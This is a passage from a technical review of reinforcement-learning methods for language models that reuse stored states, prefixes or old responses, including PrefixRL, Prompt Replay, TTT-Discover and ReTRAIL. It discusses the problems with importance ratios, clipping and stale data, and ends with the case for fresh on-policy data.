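| RLTF | 55.1 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 32.7 |
| RRL, model's own states only | 56.9 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 34.2 |
| RRL, reference-solution states only | 57.1 | 22.6 | 6.4 | 34.5 |
| RRL, both | 57.3 | 23.5 | 7.9 | 35.2 |

Replaying only the model's own states gained 2.5 points over PPO, so the buffer helps even without outside solutions. But the method was motivated by the idea that models forget promising approaches to hard problems, and on competition problems the model's own states added only 0.7 points. Gains in mathematics were also smaller, from 68.8% to 70.7% on the school-level problems of GSM8K and from 33.3% to 34.3% on the harder MATH set. Dou and colleagues give no error bars, and the scores can't show whether replay helped the model recover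 forgotten approaches or just gave it easier starting points.

### PrefixRL on problems the model cannot solve

PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues, replaces RRL's uncertain states with prefixes of responses known to be correct. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that their main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for long reasoning, had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They then kept sampling from the model until they had one correct response to each problem, and cut each response at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This gave them 3,000 prefixed problems to train on alongside the 1,000 original problems.

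A problem's difficulty can change abruptly depending on where the solution is cut. Setlur and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy on five problems against the length of the prefix. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped.

The higher success rate matters because the model learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. With eight responses per problem, a prefix that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30% raises the share of such groups from 0.8% to 94%.

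Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with four alternatives:

- **Standard reinforcement learning** on the bare problems, with 8 to 64 responses per problem.
- **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.** The model first learns to reproduce the stored correct responses.
- **Importance-weighted reinforcement learning.** When every fresh response to a problem fails, the update adds the stored correct one, weighted by its importance ratio.
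- **LUFFY**, an existing method that puts one stored response in a group with seven fresh ones and trains on all eight.

Of the four baselines, all except standard reinforcement learning use the stored responses as targets. The strongest was fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as this baseline with half the compute, even including the compute used to find the correct responses. With equal compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was 45 points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

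The improvement carried over to new problems. Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL raised the Llama model's single-response accuracy on AIME 2025 from 38.2% to 61.3%, but they do not name the model that scored 38.2%. It can't be the strongest baseline, because they say PrefixRL beat that by only 12 points. The accompanying plot shows the Llama model before reinforcement learning and after standard reinforcement learning.

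The 38.2% more likely comes from the model before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues write that PrefixRL's lead on AIME generally widens as the model gets more attempts, and they report an 18-point lead with eight attempts. A 23-point lead with one attempt would not fit that pattern if it were measured against the same baseline. The 12-point lead is therefore the better measure of how much prefixes improve on other ways of using the same stored responses.

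Standard reinforcement learning improved the model mainly on a small subset of problems, probably those it happened to solve early, while PrefixRL's gains were spread more evenly. The share of training problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts kept rising under PrefixRL but largely leveled off under the alternatives. PrefixRL therefore did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

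### Conditioning compared with imitation

Several of these methods used the same stored responses, so Setlur and colleagues could compare the effects of conditioning the model on that text with those of training the model to produce it. One of their measurements was entropy, which here means how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same response every time, so it has little chance of discovering a better one.

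Fine-tuning on the stored responses sharply reduced entropy, and subsequent reinforcement learning drove it as low as 0.01, roughly the entropy of a model that gives one token 99.9% of the probability at every step. Single-attempt accuracy improved, but the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts began to fall after about 100 updates. PrefixRL kept most of the model's original entropy.

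Part of this damage may come from the small number of stored responses. The fine-tuning data contained one response per problem, or 1,000 in all. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set would partly solve the problem but would require more sampling beforehand.

They also tracked a running average of the gradient and how much individual gradients varied around it. The average shows the direction training consistently pushes the model, and the variation is noise. PrefixRL had a larger average gradient and less noise than both standard and importance-weighted reinforcement learning. The importance-weighted run was the noisiest, and its gradient spiked during training, a sign of the instability caused by updating on very improbable text.

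Conditioning on old text instead of including it in the loss explains only part of the lower noise. A model that starts halfway through a solution also writes a shorter response, which gives less noisy gradients. PrefixRL sampled fewer than half as many tokens per batch as standard reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues did not compare the methods with continuations of equal length, so their measurements support PrefixRL as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of keeping old text out of the loss.

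### Back-generalization

In some runs, Setlur and colleagues trained the model only on prefixed problems, with prefix lengths within a fixed range, and then tested it with prefixes of every length and with none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalization because improvement spreads from late states to earlier ones that the model never trained on.

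Wu and colleagues' 2.7-point gain without a summary may be a similar effect, because their training with the buffer eventually started from stored summaries.

One possible explanation is what Setlur and colleagues call stitching. The model might learn only to finish solutions from the midpoints it has practiced, and then do better on a problem given without a partial solution when it reaches one of those midpoints by itself. The way it starts such problems would not change.

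To check, they trained the model on prefixes of a single problem and counted how often its responses named particular theorems. More than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. During training, the model used that theorem less and shifted toward Dirichlet's theorem, which it had named in under 2% of its early responses. The same shift appeared in the opening parts of its responses to the problem without a prefix, where it had received no training. This is evidence against stitching and shows that a model can abandon the approach in its prefix, but it rests on keyword counts for two problems.

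#### Related and unrelated problems

Setlur and colleagues then asked what kind of context helps. They replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution, and trained the model to solve a target problem with that example in view. They used three problems:

- **Friends.** Among 300 people, no one has more than $k-1$ friends. For what smallest $k$ might it be impossible to add friendships so that everyone has exactly $k$?
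- **League.** A league has divisions of 16 and 14 teams, and within each division every team has played every other. What is the smallest $k$ for which extra games between the divisions can give every team exactly $k$ games?
- **Sphere.** A sphere's projection onto a plane is a given parabola, and the task is to find the height of the point of projection.

The friends and league problems have the same structure, since both are about whether a network can exist in which every member has the same number of connections. The sphere problem is unrelated.

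Training on the league problem alone raised the chance of solving it at least once in four attempts to 18%, with little effect on the friends problem. With the solved friends problem also in the context, that chance rose to 63%. The model's success rate on the friends problem by itself reached 60%, although that problem had appeared only as context. Training on unrelated pairs worked about as well as training on the target alone.

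The model had not simply memorized the solution to the friends problem, since the probability it gave to that text barely increased and it tended to reach the answer in other words. Setlur and colleagues speculate that different texts can lead to similar internal representations, particularly when a model backtracks and reconsiders the problem. If so, rewards earned in one context would also change the model's behavior in others. The experiment covered only three problems, so it can support this idea but not show how general it is.

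#### Long prefixes and prefixes from another model

Back-generalization weakens when the training states are too far from the start of the solution. When training used only very long prefixes, improvement on problems without a prefix took much longer to appear, though it was measurable after 800 updates.

Results also depend on which model wrote the prefixes. When the Llama model trained on prefixes from Qwen, it did about as well on training and test problems as it had with its own. However, in a run that used only long Qwen prefixes, back-generalization remained limited even after 800 updates. Training Qwen on Llama's prefixes worked less well than the reverse, and finding correct Llama responses took more compute. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's prefixes contain more useful intermediate steps. They recommend using a broad range of prefix lengths when the prefixes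 come from another model.

### New states or easier problems

A prefix puts the model in a state it would rarely reach on its own and also makes the problem easier. PrefixRL's gains could come from either effect, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

If stored prefixes help by making problems easier, the benefit should depend on how many groups contain both successes and failures. Two prefixes that give the same success rate should then be equally useful, whatever their content, and adding starting states should not help on a problem that the model already solves half the time. If prefixes help by improving coverage, their content and variety should matter even when success rates are equal. The trained model should also lose less accuracy when the context at test time is unfamiliar.

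Several facts favor reduced difficulty as the explanation for PrefixRL's gains. The gains are large even though the set of starting states is narrow, with three fixed points along a single response to each problem. Standard methods had almost nothing to learn from on the training problems. When problems were given without a prefix, the share on which every response failed also fell faster during training under PrefixRL than under standard reinforcement learning.

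The effect of prefix length is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Very long prefixes make the problem easiest, but improvement spreads from them most slowly. This fits the theoretical results on restarts, in which training helps only if it includes the states that matter at test time. But learning can also slow because the problem has become too easy. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a failure.

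The test with unrelated problems does not separate the explanations either. An unrelated solved problem adds a new state without making the target easier. It brought no benefit, which counts against the idea that any additional state helps. But a related solved problem supplies a useful strategy, so it probably changes both the target's difficulty and the coverage of relevant states.

#### Replaying problems without adding states

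A buffer can also increase the number of useful groups without creating any new states. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores only problems, and the current model always writes new responses starting from the problem alone. After each update, the method keeps the problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and brings them back at least ten updates later, up to 15 times each. It gives priority to problems with success rates near one half.

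The preference follows from the size of the learning signal. With a success rate of $p$, rewards of 0 and 1 have variance

$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 at one half and 0.0475 at 5%. Baroian and Berger show that the expected squared gradient grows in proportion to this variance. They let replayed problems fill up to 75% of each batch and drew the rest from the full dataset, so that the model would still see problems outside the middle range.

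Baroian and Berger trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one mathematics dataset and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on two, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. As intended, replay left fewer problems with no successes, made advantages larger, and raised accuracy faster at first. Accuracy then leveled off, and training without replay caught up. In two of the three comparisons, they ran the baseline for longer, and its accuracy leveled off about 2 points higher.

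Baroian and Berger suggest that reusing problems so heavily caused overfitting. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and their attempt to tune the method failed. In their tuning runs with a small Qwen2.5-Math model, training on the same 32 problems at every step did as well as training on 13,000. Other researchers have found that related models improve even with random rewards, so Baroian and Berger disregarded these tuning results.

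Prompt Replay therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final model, whereas PrefixRL improved both. We would expect this difference even if PrefixRL helped only by making problems easier, so it does not favor the coverage argument over that explanation. Prompt Replay gives the model extra practice on problems it already solves some of the time, but it does not help with problems the model always fails, which PrefixRL makes learnable.

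A better experiment would hold success rates constant. One group of models could train on several prefixes from a single correct response and another on prefixes from several different responses, with prefix lengths chosen so that the starting model succeeds equally often from both sets. If the more varied prefixes still led to better results, that would be evidence for coverage. Setlur and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the two explanations may be hard to separate completely, since a good policy often visits the states from which success is likely.

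### Restarting from complete solutions

For many practical tasks, a partial solution is a complete attempt that could be better, such as a program that runs correctly but slowly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which keeps such attempts in a buffer and trains the model while it works on a single problem. A stored solution goes into the context, the model writes a new one, and the update trains on what it wrote. Earlier systems such as AlphaEvolve also improve stored solutions, but they keep the model's weights fixed. *CURIO* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of task, distinguishes its baselines in the same way, with TTT-Discover updating the policy and SimpleTES reusing earlier work with a frozen one.

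To choose a starting solution $s$, the program looks for the highest value of

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward so far among solutions written from $s$, and $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. $T$ is the total number of restarts, $n(s)$ is the number from $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ sets how strongly the program favors less-used solutions. With this formula, the program favors promising solutions but doesn't return to the same few every time.

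Each of 50 updates uses 512 new attempts, 64 from each of eight starting solutions. Because only the best solution matters, the training objective also differs from the usual one. It gives an attempt with reward $R$ the advantage

$$\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}-1$$

before a penalty for drifting from the original model. Take four attempts with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the mean, as ordinary training does, gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta=2$, this formula gives −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and 2.46, so only the best attempt becomes more likely.

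TTT-Discover set several records using an open model of 120 billion parameters, at a cost of about $500 per problem. It improved the best upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Its code for a common operation in protein-structure models ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It did not beat the previous best result on a mathematical inequality or the top human entry in a second chip-programming competition.

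On the first of these chip tasks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested one version of the method without the stored solutions and another without the training. They measured runtimes with their own timing system and gave every version the same number of attempts.

| Objective used to update the weights | Choice of starting solution | Best runtime, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the best attempt | Formula above | 1,203 |
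| Favors the best attempt | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Average reward | Formula above | 1,986 |
| No updates | Formula above | 2,061 |
| Favors the best attempt | No stored solutions | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No stored solutions | 5,329 |
| No updates | No stored solutions | 5,352 |

Without stored solutions, training hardly helped. Stored solutions alone cut the runtime by 61%. Training from them cut it by a further 42% with the objective that favors the best attempt, but by only 4% with the usual objective. The table gives the best result from one run of each version on one task, so chance may explain the small differences, but the effect of the stored solutions is too large to dismiss.

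These results show how much starting states can matter, but not that practice in varied states makes a policy robust. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the benefit to depth, since each restart continues an earlier attempt and lets the model build solutions too complex to write in one go. They point out that their policy doesn't need to perform well in a wide range of states, because nobody will use it after it has solved the problem. The method needs rewards that distinguish better solutions from worse ones, so it doesn't yet apply to problems marked only right or wrong.

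### Rewinding an agent's environment

When an agent acts in an environment, a mistake can damage the environment's state as well as the agent's text. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a box pushed into the wrong corner can never be moved out. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) give their agents an action that restores an earlier state of the environment. Before rewinding, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The program then deletes the abandoned steps from the context but keeps the reflection, so the agent can use it when it continues from the earlier state.

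Their method, ReTRAIL, does train the weights on the revisited states. It masks the steps before the restored state and trains on the continuation, which receives the advantage

$$A=\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{task}}(S)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{state}}(G)$$

$S$ measures progress on the task when the continuation ends, and $G$ is the reward collected from the restored state onward. Each Norm standardizes the scores within a group, as GRPO does. The first group contains all attempts at the task, and the second contains only continuations from the same state with the same preceding steps. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second comparison.

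ReTRAIL also trains on the reflections. The reward for each is the progress made after the rewind minus the progress of the abandoned branch. Unlike the buffers discussed so far, ReTRAIL keeps old states only for one attempt at a task, or a few linked attempts. The current policy has therefore just visited the states the agent returns to, which avoids much of the staleness of a buffer that persists through training.

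Ye and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four text-based tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for two of them. LaMer, an earlier method, teaches agents to learn from previous attempts, but during training it starts each attempt from the beginning.

| Task and training | No rewinding | Rewinding, one attempt | Rewinding, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, GRPO | 54.6 | 51.6 | 60.8 |
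| MineSweeper, LaMer | 55.4 | 57.2 | 70.8 |
| MineSweeper, ReTRAIL | 58.8 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 70.3 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 72.1 | 70.5 | 83.3 |
| Sokoban, ReTRAIL | 76.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |

The GRPO results show that just allowing an agent to rewind could make it perform worse, so agents need to be trained to do it well. The reflections matter most over several attempts. When Ye and colleagues gave the agent the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of reflections, its success on MineSweeper with three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7%. Remembering a failed move after a rewind is especially useful in MineSweeper because the move can reveal where a mine is.

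Practice in revisited states helped agents much less when they could not rewind at test time. Without rewinding, ReTRAIL was less than a point ahead of the best alternative for each task on three of the four tasks, and 2.3 points behind on Sokoban. It did better than plain GRPO on all four, but so did BEACON, an existing training method. This effect is weaker than back-generalization, although ReTRAIL's tasks were not so hard that training would have constantly failed without the revisited starting states.

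Ye and colleagues are unusual in counting states. At test time, their agents visited a median of 14 different states on MineSweeper and 11.5 on Sokoban, compared with 11 and 8 for LaMer, and took fewer actions in successful attempts. These counts measure how widely the trained agents explore, but not the coverage in the training data, which Ye and colleagues did not vary separately.

They tested the agents on harder boards, with more mines or more boxes. With three attempts, ReTRAIL still led on the hardest versions, by 63.9% to 45.3% on MineSweeper and 55.2% to 45.5% on Sokoban. But this lead doesn't show that ReTRAIL was more robust to added difficulty. Its success on MineSweeper fell by 31 points from the standard boards, while the strongest alternative on the hardest boards fell by at most 26, since no alternative started above 70.8%. On Sokoban, ReTRAIL fell by 39 points and the strongest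 alternative by at most 40.

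## What goes wrong when old responses are used as training targets

In the experiments with summaries and partial solutions, updates changed only the probability of text that the current model had just written. When a stored response is the training target, both the text and its advantage come from an older version of the model. The standard correction for this mismatch fails on long responses, and the usual substitutes fix only part of the problem.

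### The importance ratio of a whole response

If the old policy was twice as likely as the current one to write a certain response, that response appears twice as often in the stored data as it would in fresh data. Importance sampling compensates by giving it half the weight. The weight is the response's importance ratio. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, accordingly write the ratio as a product over the $T$ tokens:

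$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Gradients weighted by $\rho(y)$ are correct on average if the old policy could have written anything the current one might write, but their variance is high. Suppose the current model gives each token of a 5,000-token response 0.1% more probability than the old model did. The ratio is $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. If it gives each token of another 5,000-token response 0.1% less, the ratio is about 0.007. The first response then gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, although the two models assign nearly the same probability to each token.

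Random variation in the token ratios does as much damage as a consistent bias. If each token's ratio averages 1 but typically misses it by about 3%, its square averages 1.001, and the square of the product of the ratios across a response averages 148. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, 512 such responses provide about as much information as three or four fresh ones.

### Correcting one token at a time

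Most training code therefore drops the product and multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio:

$$\tilde g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t} w_t\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This keeps the weights close to 1, but the gradient is no longer correct on average. Splitting the full ratio at token $t$ shows what is missing:

$$\rho(y)=\Big(\prod_{s<t}w_s\Big)\times w_t\times\Big(\prod_{s>t}w_s\Big)$$

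The product on the left measures how much more or less often the current model would reach this prefix. The product on the right accounts for how differently it would continue, and therefore for its expected reward. The token-level method keeps only $w_t$. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) points out that this leaves both the prefixes and the continuations distributed as they were under the old policy.

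Prefixes are states, so this shifts the distribution of training states, and nothing corrects the shift. Suppose the old model began half its answers to a geometry problem by setting up coordinates, and the current model does so one time in twenty. The correction reduces the weight of the few tokens that make that choice, but the thousands of tokens after it keep roughly their full weight. Training therefore puts about ten times as much weight on the coordinate approach as the current model's behavior would justify.

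Li, Li and colleagues prove that the token-level gradient for a response differs from the fully corrected one by at most

$$|A(x,y)|\,\big(e^{D}-1\big)\sum_t\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big\|,\qquad D=\sum_t|\log w_t|$$

In both 5,000-token examples with steady ratios, $D$ is about 5 and $e^D-1$ is about 147. The actual error may be far below this upper limit, but the limit is too loose to be useful at response lengths common for reasoning models.

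### Clipping and what it removes

GRPO adds a second safeguard, called clipping. For each token it uses the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\big(w_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. If the response succeeded, the token receives no gradient because its ratio is already above 1.2, but if the response failed, the gradient still pulls the probability back down. Clipping therefore blocks only updates that would move a token further from the old policy.

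This asymmetry can bias training even when errors in the advantage estimates are random. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a token's ratio is above the upper limit and its true advantage is zero, but noise makes the estimate positive or negative with equal probability. Clipping removes the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so on average training lowers the token's probability when it should leave it unchanged.

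Clipping also removes some kinds of tokens more than others. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 90 million tokens from a run on very old data. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the less certain the model tended to be about which token to write. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus", "determine" and "verify", which begin or connect steps of reasoning. So when data is stale, clipping discards much of the gradient at the points where the model decides what to do next.

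### Training on data that is exactly 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues delayed data on purpose to measure how much staleness harms training. They put each batch of fresh responses in a buffer, waited for a fixed number of updates, trained on the batch once, and then discarded it. This separates the effect of the data's age from the effect of repetition. The longest delay was 256 updates. Even the runs without a deliberate delay used data up to three updates old, because each batch was split across four updates.

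They trained six models on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks. M2PO is their own remedy.

| Model | GRPO, no added delay | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
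| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

GRPO lost 2.6 to 10.6 points when trained on old data. To find out whether the data or the algorithm caused the loss, Zheng and colleagues turned clipping off. Training on the same old data then gave much higher accuracy than the clipped run, at times matching training on fresh data, before accuracy collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse" and conclude that old responses still contain most of the useful information, but that clipping discards it.

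M2PO is designed to keep that information without the collapse. It calculates $(\log w_t)^2$ for every token that clipping could affect, then removes the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest falls below 0.04. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.22 or 0.82, but individual ratios can be further from 1 as long as most are close to it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for ordinary clipping.

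These results show that a model can learn well from responses 256 updates old, but not that old responses are as good as fresh ones, because the table has no M2PO run on fresh data. On Qwen3-Base-1.7B, M2PO with old data beat GRPO with fresh data by 3.6 points, which suggests that M2PO is a better algorithm in that setting and might do even better with fresh data. Zheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the test benchmarks, so the scores don't reflect any later decline.

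Zheng and colleagues also tried five other published methods at the same delay. Only one remained stable, and it lost accuracy much as GRPO did. Most of the others broke down early in training.

### Why the number of updates is a poor measure of age

A much shorter delay can also cause problems. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with software that generates responses while updating the model, and they limited how many updates old a response could be. Looser limits slowed learning over the first 400 steps, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

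Eight updates at a high learning rate can change a model more than 80 updates at a low one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and $S$, the number of updates before the copy of the model that writes responses receives new weights. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed. The results were identical for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

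| Updates between refreshes ($S$) | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | No collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S$ multiplied by the learning rate. Every run in the table with a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less survived, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Doubling the age of the data therefore required halving the learning rate to avoid collapse. The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. With $S=16$, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 160 but did not prevent it. Some of the 3-billion-parameter runs improved on both training and test problems before failing, so a short experiment could have made an unstable setting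 look good.

The grid contains no run with $S=1$, and every run at the two highest learning rates collapsed, so the results don't show whether fresh data would have helped at those rates. The evidence that staleness matters is from the two lower rates, where only the runs with fresher data avoided collapse. Song and colleagues repeated only some of the runs with other random seeds, and they measured collapse times only to the nearest refresh. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B with $S=16$, collapse took twice as long at each rate, so the exact thresholds do not transfer between models.

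### Training only on stored programs

The extreme case is a run that generates no new responses. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six code models for ten epochs on 8,321 Python programs people had submitted to 609 programming problems. The dataset records whether each program passed its tests. Every group of four contained at least one correct and one incorrect program, which guaranteed a learning signal. The update used no importance ratios. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, with the best learning rate found for each model.

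| Model | Before training | Peak | Epoch of peak | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the six models improved considerably and then lost most or all of their gains. The sixth hardly changed. Part of the early improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. The larger DeepSeek model started at 3% and the smaller one at 56%, which is hard to explain by differences in programming ability.

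The programs came from people, not earlier versions of the models, but this mattered little at first. Anand and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores for its own preferred token and for the token in the dataset, and found it close to zero at the start. The gap then widened because the models changed while the data stayed the same. It grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for incorrect ones. The variance of the stored tokens' log-probabilities exceeded 3,000 in two collapsed runs and stayed below 0.12 in stable runs at low learning rates, but those low rates produced little or no improvement.

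The experiment made ten passes over the same programs, so it cannot separate the effects of repetition from those of staleness. The result still suggests that filling a buffer once and repeatedly drawing from it is risky.

### Old failures do the most harm

Several research groups trace the instability to stored responses with negative advantages. A simple calculation suggests why. In an update without importance ratios, the push on a token's raw score is its advantage multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The push fades to zero as a good token rises from 50% toward 100%, but it doubles as a bad token falls from 50% toward zero, and it continues however unlikely the token becomes. The probability taken from the bad token also moves to other tokens, and the stored response doesn't show which of them is better.

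Importance ratios don't fully prevent this runaway. They give little weight to a token that the model has nearly abandoned, but they don't protect the tokens after it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that collapse begins with low-ratio tokens in responses with negative advantages, and that the damaging updates are on the text after them. This is consistent with the gap in the token-level correction. Once a stored response contains a token the current model would no longer write, everything after it comes from a state the model no longer reaches, yet each later token can have a ratio near 1 and so receive full weight. The same study found that widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning on old data.

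The imbalance also affects how much the model explores. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) found that negative-advantage samples dominate the gradient when data is old. In its GRPO runs at several levels of staleness, entropy fell faster and training became less stable as the data got older.

DeepSeek filters stale responses on this basis in its large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a rule that drops a response $o$ from the update only if it meets both of these conditions:

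$$A<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}>\delta$$

Here $q$ is the question, $|o|$ is the number of tokens, and $\delta$ is a threshold the developers choose. Averaging over tokens prevents long responses from failing the test just because they are long. A successful response stays in the update however old it is. The reasoning is that a model benefits from learning about its own mistakes, but mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek's developers say the rule stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs, but they give no measurements. Their old probabilities come from the software that generated the responses, which computes slightly different values from the training software, so the rule also catches mismatches unrelated to age.

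### Penalizing drift instead of clipping

Bai and colleagues replace clipping with a penalty. Their method, Proximal KL, compares the current model with a recent frozen copy, $\pi_k$, and reduces the advantage of token $i$ to

$$A-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\mathrm{clip}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_k(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},\,-0.05,\,0.05\right)$$

with $\beta=0.3$ as the recommended setting. If the current model gives each of the remaining 200 tokens 1% more probability than the frozen copy does, the advantage falls by about 0.6. A token thus loses credit when the text that follows it has already become more likely, and no token drops out of the update entirely.

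They prove that an idealized version, without the limits of ±0.05 and without GRPO's normalization, settles only at the best policy for the penalized objective, whatever mixture of old policies produced the responses. The proof assumes that the old policies cover every relevant state and that the model can adjust its behavior in each state independently. Under the second assumption, how often training visits each state affects how fast the model learns but not which policy it reaches, so the uncorrected prefixes do no lasting harm. A real network shares its weights across states, so this guarantee does not apply to it, and the PrefixRL theorems have the same limitation.

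In one set of experiments, Bai and colleagues refreshed the model that wrote the responses only once every 64 updates, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They compared four methods, all of which used token-level ratios:

- **Plain policy gradient**, with no clipping, suffered large drops in training accuracy at 8 and 32 billion parameters.
- **CISPO**, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, also dropped at those sizes, and collapsed at 1.7 billion as well.
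- **GRPO**, with ordinary clipping, did not collapse but learned slowly. The 8-billion-parameter model needed about 640 updates to reach 50% training accuracy.
- **Proximal KL** did not collapse either, and reached 50% after about 200 updates.

Importance ratios alone were therefore not enough to keep training stable. Bai and colleagues also tested the methods on new problems, with staleness limits of up to 16 updates. Proximal KL beat GRPO in all seven comparisons on old or reused data, by at most 2.6 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, when the staleness level rose from 4 to 16, GRPO's average fell from 47.2% to 46.1% and Proximal KL's rose from 48.1% to 48.4%. Changes this small could be due to chance. The two methods performed about equally well with fully fresh data, so Proximal KL's advantage seems to come from how it handles old data.

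### The case for fresh data

A fresh response avoids these problems without any correction. Its importance ratio is exactly 1, its prefixes are states that the current model reaches, and its advantage describes the current model. Fresh data also exposes new mistakes. If an update makes a bad token more likely, the model soon samples it, gets a low reward, and learns to avoid it. A stored response can't reveal an error that the model began making only after the response was stored. The passive Q-learning agents failed for a similar reason, and DAgger avoids this problem by collecting new data after every change of policy.

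Training on fresh data may also do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor* (September 2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did when both reached similar performance on a new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model's behavior on the new task had moved from the original model's, and on-policy training tended to find solutions close to the original. In *Retaining by Doing* (October 2025), Chen and colleagues found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to the on-policy data rather than other features of the algorithm.

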